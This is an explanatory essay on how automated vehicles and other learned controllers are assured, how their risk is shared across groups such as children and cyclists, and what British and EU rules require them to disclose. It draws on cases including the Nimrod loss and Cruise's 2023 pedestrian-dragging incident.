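Developers can use published methods and standards to structure a safety case. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has six stages, from defining the safety requirements for a learned component to checking it in the finished system, and each stage produces part of the safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists the topics that a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't set an acceptable crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in 2024, extends existing safety standards for road vehicles to AI. According to the Department for Transport, a planned United Nations regulation on automated driving would also require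 a structured safety case.

### Explanations as evidence

The shuttle's safety case contains no explanations of individual decisions, but they could strengthen it, mainly by helping engineers find faults. Suppose a saliency map shows that the shuttle's detector responds strongly to the painted stripes of pedestrian crossings. The engineers could then have volunteers step out where there are no stripes. If the detector misses some of them, the tests prompted by the map have shown that the first sub-claim is false. Even an unreliable map can be useful for this, because a false lead only leads to some extra testing.

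Using explanations to show that a fault is absent is much harder. Engineers might examine 300 correct detections and find that the map highlights the person every time. At best, this shows that the detector relies on something else in fewer than 1 per cent of such cases, and only if the map is faithful, which needs its own evidence.

Checking that a system is right for the right reason matters most when the company wants to use it somewhere new. A pedestrian detector that relies on crossing stripes could have a perfect record in a town where everyone uses the crossings, then fail in a town where people don't. A detector that responds to the shape and movement of people is more likely to work in both. Tests that remove the stripes and keep the person, or the reverse, can distinguish the two detectors without a saliency map. These tests can provide evidence for the move that more miles in the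 first town could not.

Explanations are poor evidence of how often something goes wrong. A thousand sensible explanations from a vision-language-action model don't show that it brakes in time, and may not even show why it braked. An explanation that reassures passengers is not evidence of safety at all. The Department for Transport left explainability out of its draft principles, saying other parts of the rules could deal with it better. This is reasonable for principles on how cars should behave, but a company that wants to bring an American car to London may still need to know what the car's detector relies on.

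### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had failed to identify the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they had treated the safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer left many hazards unresolved when it handed over its work, and the independent adviser approved that work without examining it properly.

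The Nimrod's long record was part of the problem because it convinced people that there were no faults left to find. A robotaxi company with hundreds of millions of safe miles could easily make the same mistake.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone arguing that a system is safe will naturally collect reasons why it is, so she would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. The safety case is also usually written by the manufacturer, which wants to sell the product and controls most of the data. Some respondents to the Department for Transport's call for evidence complained that the British plans rely too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and contrasted this with how regulators treat drugs.

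Defenders reply that a maker would rely on its own evidence with or without a safety case, and that writing the argument down lets outsiders challenge it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and concentrate them on the main dangers, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". Newer methods also require authors to search for reasons why each claim might be false, which partly answers Leveson's objection. In the shuttle example, the column of doubts is useful only if someone tries hard to fill it. That person should preferably not work for the maker, and should be able to run new tests and inspect the original logs. Independence isn't enough without real checking, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser too.

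A company can also say in advance what would prove its claims wrong. When Waymo changed its software after the incidents in construction zones, it could have published the claim that its cars would no longer enter closed lanes, and promised to stop its freeway service if one did. Waymo would then have ended that service after the first violation, without an order from the DMV.

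## Is the risk shared fairly, and who decides?

A fleet of automated cars can injure fewer people overall and still be unfair to some people. The cars may work less well for some people, for example by detecting children less reliably than adults. They may also move risk from one person to another, as a car does when it passes closer to a cyclist to stay clear of oncoming traffic. Developers can reduce the first kind of unfairness by improving the system for the people it fails, but the second kind requires someone to decide how much risk each person should bear.

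### Pedestrians the software misses

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight programs that find pedestrians in images. They used 8,311 street photographs from four public collections and labelled the people in them by apparent age and gender. One collection already had labels for skin tone. They counted how often each program missed people in each group.

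In the first version of the paper, the programs' miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. The revised version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, confirms the age difference but not the skin-tone difference. The table gives the revised figures, averaged over the eight programs.

| Share of people missed (%) | Overall | Day | Night |
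|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8 | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 43.9 | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 20.3 | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 21.5 | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Light-skinned people | 30.2 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7 | 27.2 | 44.0 |

On average, the programs now missed dark-skinned people slightly less often, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap between men and women was significant only at night. The gap between adults and children was significant for all eight programs.

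The skin-tone result is still uncertain because only 789 of the labelled people had dark skin. If a program misses 30 per cent of people, a real gap of three percentage points between skin tones, in either direction, could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

Li and colleagues suggest that the programs miss children because children look smaller in the images. If so, a car would detect a child later than an adult. A child 1.2 metres tall and 20 metres away looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. Suppose a car detects people only once they look at least that tall, and brakes like the car in the earlier shield example. It could stop in time for the adult from speeds up to 66 km/h, but for the child only up to 54 km/h. An operator could therefore protect children without changing the detector, by lowering the car's speed wherever children are likely to be.

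A better detector won't necessarily treat people more equally. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest adults, 5.1 per cent, but it missed 26.6 per cent of children, about five times the rate. PRNet, the worst detector, missed 44.7 per cent of adults and 61.3 per cent of children, so its errors were far more common but more evenly spread.

These were research programs that analyzed single photographs. A robotaxi takes many successive images of a pedestrian and may also have radar or laser sensors, which don't depend on daylight. The results therefore don't show how often any commercial car fails to detect a child, but they do show that its maker should test for such failures.

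### How an average hides a group

Only 591 (about 3 per cent) of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. A developer who ignored age would have found that the programs missed about 24.3 per cent of people, barely more than the 23.8 per cent for adults alone.

Crash statistics can hide a group in the same way. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians, three of them children. A fleet with 92 per cent fewer such crashes, which is the reduction Waymo reports, would injure eight. Six of those eight could be children, twice as many as before, and the overall figure would be the same. (This is arithmetic, not evidence about Waymo.)

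Showing that a fleet is safe for a small group takes far more driving than showing that it is safe overall. By the failure-free rule, a fleet needs about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash to show that it injures people less often than human drivers do. If wheelchair users account for 2 per cent of the exposure, the fleet must drive 50 times as far, or 40 million miles, to show the same for them. For deaths, the distance rises from 275 million miles to almost 14 billion. Waymo has driven far enough to make the comparison for injuries, but it also requires records of which victims used wheelchairs and data on how often human drivers injure wheelchair users.

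Staged tests are again quicker, but they cover only the groups that engineers think to include. Respondents to a British government call for evidence on automated vehicles also asked about guide dogs, mobility aids and people who move in unusual ways. Some pointed out that developers don't test their cars on dummies of varied appearance and behaviour.

Passengers can face unequal risks too. One respondent described an American case in which two men stopped an automated car and harassed the woman riding alone in it for several minutes. A car that always stops for people in its path protects pedestrians but also lets anyone trap the passenger, a problem that counting collisions would not reveal.

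### Moving risk from one person to another

Even a car that detects everyone perfectly has to choose how close to pass each of them. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a path planner with written rules for making this choice. At each moment it does the following:

1. Generate many possible paths, and estimate the risk to each road user on each path.
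2. Sort the paths by whether they meet basic requirements, including a maximum acceptable risk.
3. Give every path in the best available category a cost.
4. Follow the cheapest path for one step, then start again.

A person's risk is *R* = *pH*, where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes the person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, this change is

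Δ*v*_A = *m*_B/(*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α),

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a stationary cyclist of 90 kg (including the bicycle) at 10 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert these changes into harm, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and people outside them. They deliberately left out age and gender.

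The planner combines several principles for sharing the risk. In an invented example, path A gives the passenger a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a cyclist a risk of 4 in 100,000. Path B moves the car away from the cyclist and towards oncoming traffic, which gives the passenger and the cyclist a risk of 3 in 100,000 each.

| Principle | What it minimises | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
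| Least total risk | Average risk per person | 2.5 | 3 | A |
| Equal treatment | Average difference between people | 3 | 0 | B |
| Protecting the worst-off | Highest risk to anyone | 4 | 3 | B |

If all three principles have equal weight, path A scores 2.5 + 3 + 4 = 9.5 and path B scores 3 + 0 + 3 = 6, so the car takes path B, which has the lower score. It would take path A only if total risk counted more than eight times as much as each of the other two principles.

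No single principle is enough. Equal treatment alone would favour a third path that put a risk of 5 on each person, although both would be safer on path A. Minimising total risk alone would let a car keep endangering cyclists whenever its passengers gained slightly more safety than the cyclists lost. The passenger also gets a ride in exchange for the risk, while the cyclist gets nothing, which favours path B but is not counted in the risk figures.

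Geisslinger and colleagues define protecting the worst-off differently, as minimising the greatest harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely it is. Their formula would rate A and B equally if a collision would injure the cyclist equally badly on either path and nobody could suffer worse. It would rate a slower path as better if a collision there was more likely but less severe. Two companies could therefore both promise to protect the worst-off and program their cars to drive differently.

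The planner also gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for creating it. Suppose the cyclist has ridden through a red light, and the planner counts only half of the cyclist's risk towards the total. The total for path A falls from 5 to 3 and the total for path B from 6 to 4.5, which strengthens the case for A. The planner never discounts a person's risk completely, because the chance of hitting that person would then have no effect on the car's choice of path. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the planner can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

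Under this principle, the planner would give less weight to the motorcyclist's risk in the Zoox crashes when deciding how hard to brake, because it treats the vehicle behind as responsible for a rear-end collision, as insurers usually do. The lower weight may be fair if he was following too closely, but not if the car braked for no good reason.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with one that considered only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenes. They gave the principles equal weight. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with their planner, while those to the car were similar. But the simulations produced few collisions, and the total harm to other road users was about the same with both planners. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers couldn't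 test the responsibility principle.

### Risk from the other person's point of view

An automated car may accurately predict a cyclist's path even though the cyclist doesn't know what the car will do. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then pulls in front. The manoeuvre may look safe from the overtaking car but dangerous to the driver being passed.

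Their planner estimates each risk twice, once from the car's side and once from the other person's. In 683 simulated scenes, they compared a car that minimised only its own estimate with one that minimised the average of both. The second car's own risk was 7.5 to 8.7 per cent higher, and the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4 to 22.3 per cent lower. Overall risk was the same or lower, so in these scenes, unlike in the choice between paths A and B, sharing risk more fairly didn't require accepting more of it in total. A car that minimised only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put so much risk on itself.

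The percentages describe estimated risk, not injuries, and the researchers had to choose how uncertain the other road users were about the car. But if the result holds on real roads, a selfish car is a poor choice even for someone who cares only about total risk. A company may still want to sell one. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a study that found passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others.

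### Trade-offs that nobody chose

When a planner's weights are written down, people can argue about them before the planner is used on the road. A cycling group could ask why equal treatment has a weight of 1, propose 2, and have engineers rerun the same scenes to see who gains and who loses. A city could refuse a permit to any company that gave cyclists less weight than passengers.

A driving policy trained end to end, from camera images to steering, balances the risks to passengers and cyclists without explicit numbers for that trade-off. If it learned by imitation, it copies how much room the recorded drivers left when passing cyclists, which may have been too little. If it learned from rewards, its designers chose penalties for different kinds of collision, but these only partly determine how it drives. Either way, nobody chose the final balance, and it can't be read from the policy's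 parameters.

Engineers can still measure how a learned policy distributes risk by running it in a simulator and estimating the risk to each person. If the policy took path A in the example, they could say it acted as though total risk counted more than eight times as much as each of the other principles. They might get a different answer in another scene, because nothing forces a learned policy to be consistent. A critic could use the measurements to object, but the company would have to retrain the policy and measure it again to find out whether retraining had fixed the problem.

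Another option is to constrain the opaque policy with written rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a separate program that monitors an autonomous system and steers it away from behaviour that would break a set of ethical rules. It resembles a shield, but its rules can cover more than collisions. People could debate those rules without understanding the policy, although the program could enforce only rules about things it can detect.

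Written weights can also give a false impression of fairness. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues adds up the risks of the road users the car has detected, and uses a neural network to predict where they will go. If the car fails to detect a child, the planner counts the child's risk as zero, whatever the weights are. Unfairness in detection can therefore undo a fair choice of weights.

Someone also has to choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues say the weights should come from a social consensus among all road users, but they also call user choice an important requirement. The two can conflict, because a passenger could set the weights to favour path A every time without the cyclist having any say.

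### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

The best-known attempt to ask the public was the Moral Machine, an online survey about cars that could not avoid killing someone. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, after collecting about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents generally preferred to save more lives over fewer, and younger people over older ones, but the strength of these preferences varied between cultures.

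In 2017, a German government ethics commission said that if an accident is unavoidable, a self-driving car must not choose between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable, but said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

The main objection to the survey is that such dilemmas almost never happen, and a car that faced one could rarely predict who would die. Ordinary manoeuvres matter more because they are so common. If a fleet faced the choice between paths A and B a million times, path A would harm about 10 passengers and 40 cyclists, and path B about 30 of each. None of those encounters would be a dilemma, but the choice of path would determine who got hurt. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a European Commission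 expert group similarly treats dilemmas as a limiting case of managing risk.

The German rule about personal characteristics also needs care when applied to everyday driving. A car that ignores age when choosing between victims can still slow down near a school. This treats children differently from adults, but few people would object. Its developer can also still record people's ages in tests, which is necessary to find out whether the car fails to detect children.

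### Britain's draft rule

British ministers plan to make fairness part of the test for allowing a car to drive itself. The previous government promised a principle on equality and fairness during the debates on the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In 2025, the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* said that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users. It listed the road users most likely to be hurt in a collision, including pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders, motorcyclists and disabled people.

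Of the 59 respondents who answered the question, 85 per cent supported a fairness principle and 10 per cent opposed it. The Department for Transport received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, so this was not a survey of the public. Safety and road-user groups were the largest category of organisation, with 11 responses. The department classed none of the organisations that responded as a disability group.

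Some opponents said that planned United Nations rules already cover fairness, so another requirement would add complexity without making anyone safer. Others thought fairness had nothing to do with road safety, or that the principles should protect all citizens anyway. The first objection would hold if the international rules required evidence for each group. The claim that fairness has nothing to do with road safety is hard to accept, because fairness concerns whose safety improves.

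Under the sixth of the Department for Transport's ten draft principles, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This wording is weaker than the aim of improving safety for all, because it allows a group's risk to rise as long as the increase isn't disproportionate, a term the draft doesn't define. Suppose human drivers making the manoeuvre in the example put a risk of 5 in 100,000 on their passengers and 3 in 100,000 on cyclists. Path A would cut the total from 8 to 5 but raise the cyclists' risk from 3 to 4. The draft doesn't make clear whether this would be acceptable.

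The principle also gives little guidance on how to share an improvement. If human drivers exposed both groups to a risk of 5, path A would cut the risk to passengers by 80 per cent and the risk to cyclists by 20 per cent. Neither group's risk would rise, so path A would probably satisfy the principle, even though cyclists would bear four-fifths of the remaining risk.

CIHT, a professional body for people who plan and run British transport, supports the sixth principle but thinks the draft protects road users too little. Under the seventh principle, cars should "interact safely" with vulnerable road users and be considerate around them. CIHT wants it to require cars to give them priority. It also argues that a car can be safe by itself and still make the roads more dangerous by adding traffic. If robotaxis halved the risk to cyclists per mile but tripled the miles driven, cyclists would face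 50 per cent more risk.

Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, object that under the sixth principle cars need only "seek to minimise" risk. They would require active steps to minimise it, though they accept that this may be too ambitious for the first cars on the road.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Parliament must approve the final version. Ministers will need crash data for each group to enforce it, whatever its wording, and several respondents asked for such data. The first British fleets will be too small to provide much. Near misses are more common and could give an earlier warning, but some companies told the Department for Transport that near misses are neither useful nor practical for judging a car's performance.

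### Widening the safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe, but it does not address who benefits and who bears the remaining risk. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to cover both. Its top claim is that a particular use of a system is ethically acceptable, meaning that the people it affects "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it.

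The first argument shows who benefits from the system, the second that the developers have managed the risk of unjustified harm, and the third that the system doesn't unduly limit people's control over their own lives. The fourth, the justice argument, builds on these three and is about whether the resulting mix of benefits, risks and limits on control is fair to each group. Transparency supports all four by giving people the information they need to check the claims.

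Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary robotaxi service that runs from a city's main railway station. The table gives a simplified version with a row added for motorcyclists.

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Collisions, harassment | Can't take over the driving |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Cars that fail to detect them | Can't opt out |
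| Motorcyclists | Fewer dangerous drivers | Needless hard braking | Can't opt out |
| Operator | Profit | Financial loss | Few |

A self-driving car company could have an excellent safety record and still find it hard to justify the risk to motorcyclists, who wouldn't have chosen that risk, while much of the benefit would go to passengers and the operator. The company could reduce the risk by making its cars brake more gently when a motorcycle is close behind, or justify it by showing that motorcyclists are much safer overall than they were among human drivers.

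The test of reasonable rejection doesn't give every group a veto, because people can object unreasonably. But someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and if the company writes the argument, it has an interest in judging few of them reasonable. Porter and colleagues want the people affected to help write and check each case. They also say that the method supports human judgement and shouldn't be automated or treated as a checklist.

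Another objection, from Munn, is that ethical principles are too abstract to mean anything, have little connection with engineering practice, and lack enforcement. Porter and colleagues reply that their method defines its terms, leaves room for detailed work such as checking training data, and could become part of regulatory approval. The last reply depends on regulators, because until they can refuse a permit when the justice argument fails, a company can write a bad argument and still deploy the system.

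*Fair by design* (2024) applies the same kind of argument to a single claim, that an AI system for advising clinicians is fair. This narrower argument is easier to write, but it separates fairness from the benefits and harms that a regulator has to weigh against it.

### Does a fair procedure earn trust?

Many supporters of the British fairness principle expect it to increase public trust. RoSPA, an accident-prevention charity, thinks that explaining the safety principles clearly could help, because public confidence in automated vehicles is low. These are opinions rather than research findings. The Department for Transport cites a survey in which a stricter safety standard had the potential to increase support significantly, but that result is about how safe the cars must be, not who had a say in the decision.

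Research in psychology suggests that people tend to accept an authority's decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair, even when the decision goes against them. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when it could make no difference, still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

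The experiment measured judgements of fairness in a low-stakes task, so it doesn't show how a consultation would affect trust in robotaxis. But it does suggest that a company could make people feel fairly treated by listening to them, even if it changed nothing. If motorcyclists trusted the company's cars more after such a consultation, their trust would be unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, because it would have risen without the cars becoming any safer for them.

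A fair procedure gives people better grounds for trust if it can change how the cars behave. Suppose a company shows its braking policy to motorcyclists before release, and they point out that the tests never included a rider close behind. If the company adds that test, finds a fault and corrects it, the consultation has made the cars safer for motorcyclists. They could check this by comparing the simulated injuries to each group of road users before and after the change. They might also find that the company had listened and still decided against them, to protect pedestrians ahead. They would then know what risk they faced and why, and could reasonably trust the company to be honest without agreeing that it had treated them fairly.

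## What must be disclosed, and to whom?

European and British rules increasingly require companies to show regulators how they tested a learned controller and how it performs in service. People injured by the controller are entitled to much less. Few of these rules would give a motorcyclist, for example, an explanation of why the car in front of him braked. The public often sees only what a company or regulator chooses to publish.

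### A scale for each audience

The international engineers' association IEEE (2022) publishes a voluntary standard, IEEE 7001-2021, for measuring the transparency of autonomous systems. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft they worked on and define transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Because people need different information, the draft has a separate scale for each of five groups, from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

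| Audience | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual describing how the system behaves in different circumstances | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" |
| Public and bystanders | The system identifies itself as a machine | Information about what data it records |
| Safety certifiers | Documents showing how the maker tested it | Source code, test materials and details of the training data |
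| Accident investigators | A recording of the scene before and during an accident | A log of the reasons for the system's main decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Proof of certified quality management | A complete audit trail, including ethical risk assessments |

The scales are independent, so a robotaxi could keep excellent logs for investigators but give its passengers no information. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and providing a user manual would be enough for that. Winfield and colleagues accept that calling such a system "compliant" would be misleading. They want its maker to state the level for each group, and they expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than others.

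An assessor awards a level after checking that the required feature is present. For users, level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" A vision-language-action model could have such a function even if its answers had little to do with the path it planned. Those answers would not meet the draft's definition of transparency, but an assessor would discover this only by testing whether the stated reasons affect the driving.

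The levels for bystanders cover what the machine is and what it records about them, but not how often it injures people. A motorcyclist would probably find the injury rate more useful.

### Operators

An operator needs to know whether a system is working within its limits, early enough to override it if it isn't. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, has developed the most detailed expectations for this. Its *Concept Paper* covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The paper distinguishes operational explainability, which serves people such as pilots and air traffic controllers while they work, from explainability for engineers during development and for investigators afterwards.

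EASA wants developers to identify which outputs need an explanation during operation, and to present each explanation clearly and when the user can act on it. The explanation should help the user judge whether the output is appropriate. The system should also give a confidence level for its outputs and detect when conditions are outside those it was designed for. It should record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what it did and how the user responded.

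This is a better standard than requiring an explanation, because it depends on whether the user can tell good advice from bad. The display of relevant aircraft in Project Bluebird would partly meet it, since the display helped controllers find an agent's mistakes. An explanation that arrived after the aircraft had passed would not meet the standard, even if it were well written.

EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. It can still apply those objectives to individual projects seeking approval. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and invited comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply these specifications to particular fields, such as aircraft certification and air traffic management. Until EASA adopts final rules, a developer can't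 assume that meeting the draft objectives will be enough for approval.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, water or heating. The maker will have to tell the operator, such as a power grid company, how accurate the system is, which circumstances could make it dangerous and how to interpret its output. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

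### Affected people

Legal rights to an explanation are much narrower than the moral right that Vredenburgh defends. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 permits these decisions only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent, and generally lets the person put their case to a human and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

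The EU's Court of Justice clarified this phrase on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the firm might satisfy the duty by telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

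A company can produce this kind of explanation for an opaque system by changing the data and running the system again. The explanation has to describe what the company actually did, so a story that is merely plausible doesn't meet the duty. The ruling therefore comes close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

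This right probably does not help a motorcyclist who hits a braking robotaxi. The car's cameras may have recorded images that identify him, but the car braked because of something in front of it. Calling this a decision about him would stretch the wording of Article 22. He has a better chance of getting a copy of the images, since Article 15 also gives people access to their own personal data.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates another right to an explanation. If an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and it excludes one of the listed uses, critical infrastructure.

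Suppose a learned controller cuts power to one district to prevent a wider blackout, and a resident's medical equipment stops working. The grid operator would be entitled to information about the controller, but the resident would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. This makes some sense, because the controller was managing a network, not making a decision about the resident personally. But the resident could be harmed far more than someone who is refused a phone contract.

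The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft almost entirely to their own safety laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future rules under those laws, so similar transparency duties may eventually apply to vehicles. Article 86 doesn't currently give the motorcyclist a right to ask a robotaxi company why its car braked.

Patients can be left without a right to an explanation under either law. If a doctor prescribes a dose that an AI system recommended, a human has made the decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR normally doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply either if the dosing system counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The patient might still succeed under the GDPR if the doctor relied so heavily on the system that its recommendation was effectively the decision. The Court of Justice accepted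 a similar argument about credit scores in 2023.

An injured person may learn more by suing. The EU's new product liability directive covers products, including software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

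This would probably serve the motorcyclist better than a right to an explanation. His lawyer could ask for the car's logs, and an expert could use them to check the company's account. But he would have to bring a case and pay for the expert, which few people will do over a minor injury.

### Regulators

A regulator needs enough information to decide whether to approve a system, and later whether to withdraw it. The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, show that their test methods are sound, and have a safety management system that includes monitoring the cars and reporting on their performance in service. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected the regulation, if adopted, to come into force in early 2027.

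EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets approval rules for automated driving systems. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses how these rules deal with systems that regulators can't fully inspect. He starts from three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished: a company may keep an algorithm secret, outsiders may lack the skill to understand it, or it may be too complex for anyone to follow. He adds a fourth, the opacity of behaviour that emerges only when a system interacts with an open physical environment. Disclosure can remove the secrecy, but it can't make a complex network understandable or show how a car will behave in a situation it has never encountered.

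According to Eriksson, European regulators have responded in three ways. They limit the conditions in which a system may drive. They test how the whole vehicle behaves in chosen scenarios rather than how its components work internally. And they rely increasingly on road tests and on monitoring after the vehicle is on sale. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainties, and that the public have become subjects in a continuing experiment.

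Testing a car's behaviour is reasonable when nobody can read its driving policy. But participants in a drug trial normally agree to it first, whereas people on the road have no such choice. If their exposure to a car is part of how regulators find out whether it is safe, they have a strong claim to see the results.

### Why Britain left explainability out

British ministers also decided to judge cars mainly by their behaviour, after considering a separate requirement for explainability. The government of 2023 to 2024 had listed explainability as a possible safety principle for automated vehicles. In its 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport described it as a "core enabler of regulating AI safety" but proposed to leave it out of the principles. The department expected explainability to help the regulator that monitors cars in use and the inspectors who investigate incidents.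 It said the wider rules might set expectations for companies, and that research was still developing.

The Department for Transport proposed to leave out principles on cyber resilience and on the ability to drive without human monitoring or control, as well as the one on explainability. It asked a single question about all three exclusions and received 61 answers. 61 per cent of respondents agreed with the approach, 26 per cent disagreed and 13 per cent didn't know. The figures therefore don't show how many supported leaving out explainability alone. The great majority of the roughly 16 respondents who disagreed wanted a principle on explainability, cyber resilience or both.

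Those who wanted explainability argued that people need to understand why a car behaved as it did before they can trust it. They also thought that leaving out explainability could weaken ethical oversight and make fairness harder to ensure. Some who agreed with the department that it should be left out warned that this must not reduce transparency.

The draft principles of June 2026 again left out explainability. The Department for Transport said that explainability and cyber resilience were "best dealt with elsewhere". The draft refers readers to a document describing the government's emerging approach to cyber security, but to no equivalent document on explainability.

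The department's decision is easier to defend than its critics suggest. The principles help ministers decide whether a car can drive safely and legally, and explanations of a car's decisions don't make it drive better. Public trust is a weak reason to require explanations, because they raise trust only slightly on average and can raise it even when it isn't warranted. Fairness is a stronger reason when developers must defend a choice about who bears risk. But developers can find out that a car fails to detect children by testing how well it detects them, without explaining any single error.

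The best argument for a duty is the department's own, that regulators and inspectors need to find out why something went wrong. The duty must be set out somewhere, though not necessarily in the safety principles. The detailed regulations, which the government aims to complete in the second half of 2027, could require companies to keep the sensor data from every serious incident and the exact version of the software, so that inspectors could rerun the event.

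The draft's fifth principle does include a simpler kind of transparency, which is that a car should behave in ways other road users understand and signal clearly what it is about to do. For example, an early brake light would help a motorcyclist more than an explanation after the crash.

### Investigators

Investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's account. At level 2 of the draft IEEE scale, a robot keeps a time-stamped log of its sensor inputs, the user's commands and its own actions. At level 3 the log also includes high-level decisions and follows a standard format. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticises driverless cars for carrying only simple event recorders, which showed what went wrong but not why.

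Winfield and colleagues set level 3 for an imaginary hospital cleaning robot. They consider the higher levels unnecessary because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn, which suggests that a learned driving system should aim higher. But for a network that turns images into steering commands, a level 2 log and a preserved copy of the software may be more useful than a level 4 log, because the network has no list of reasons to record and any explanation it writes may misrepresent how it made a decision.

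Even a complete log is useful only if investigators learn what is in it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over to clear the road, dragging her about six metres.

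Cruise staff met regulators the next day. Lawyers the company later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. The company also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reports and a $500,000 fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report.

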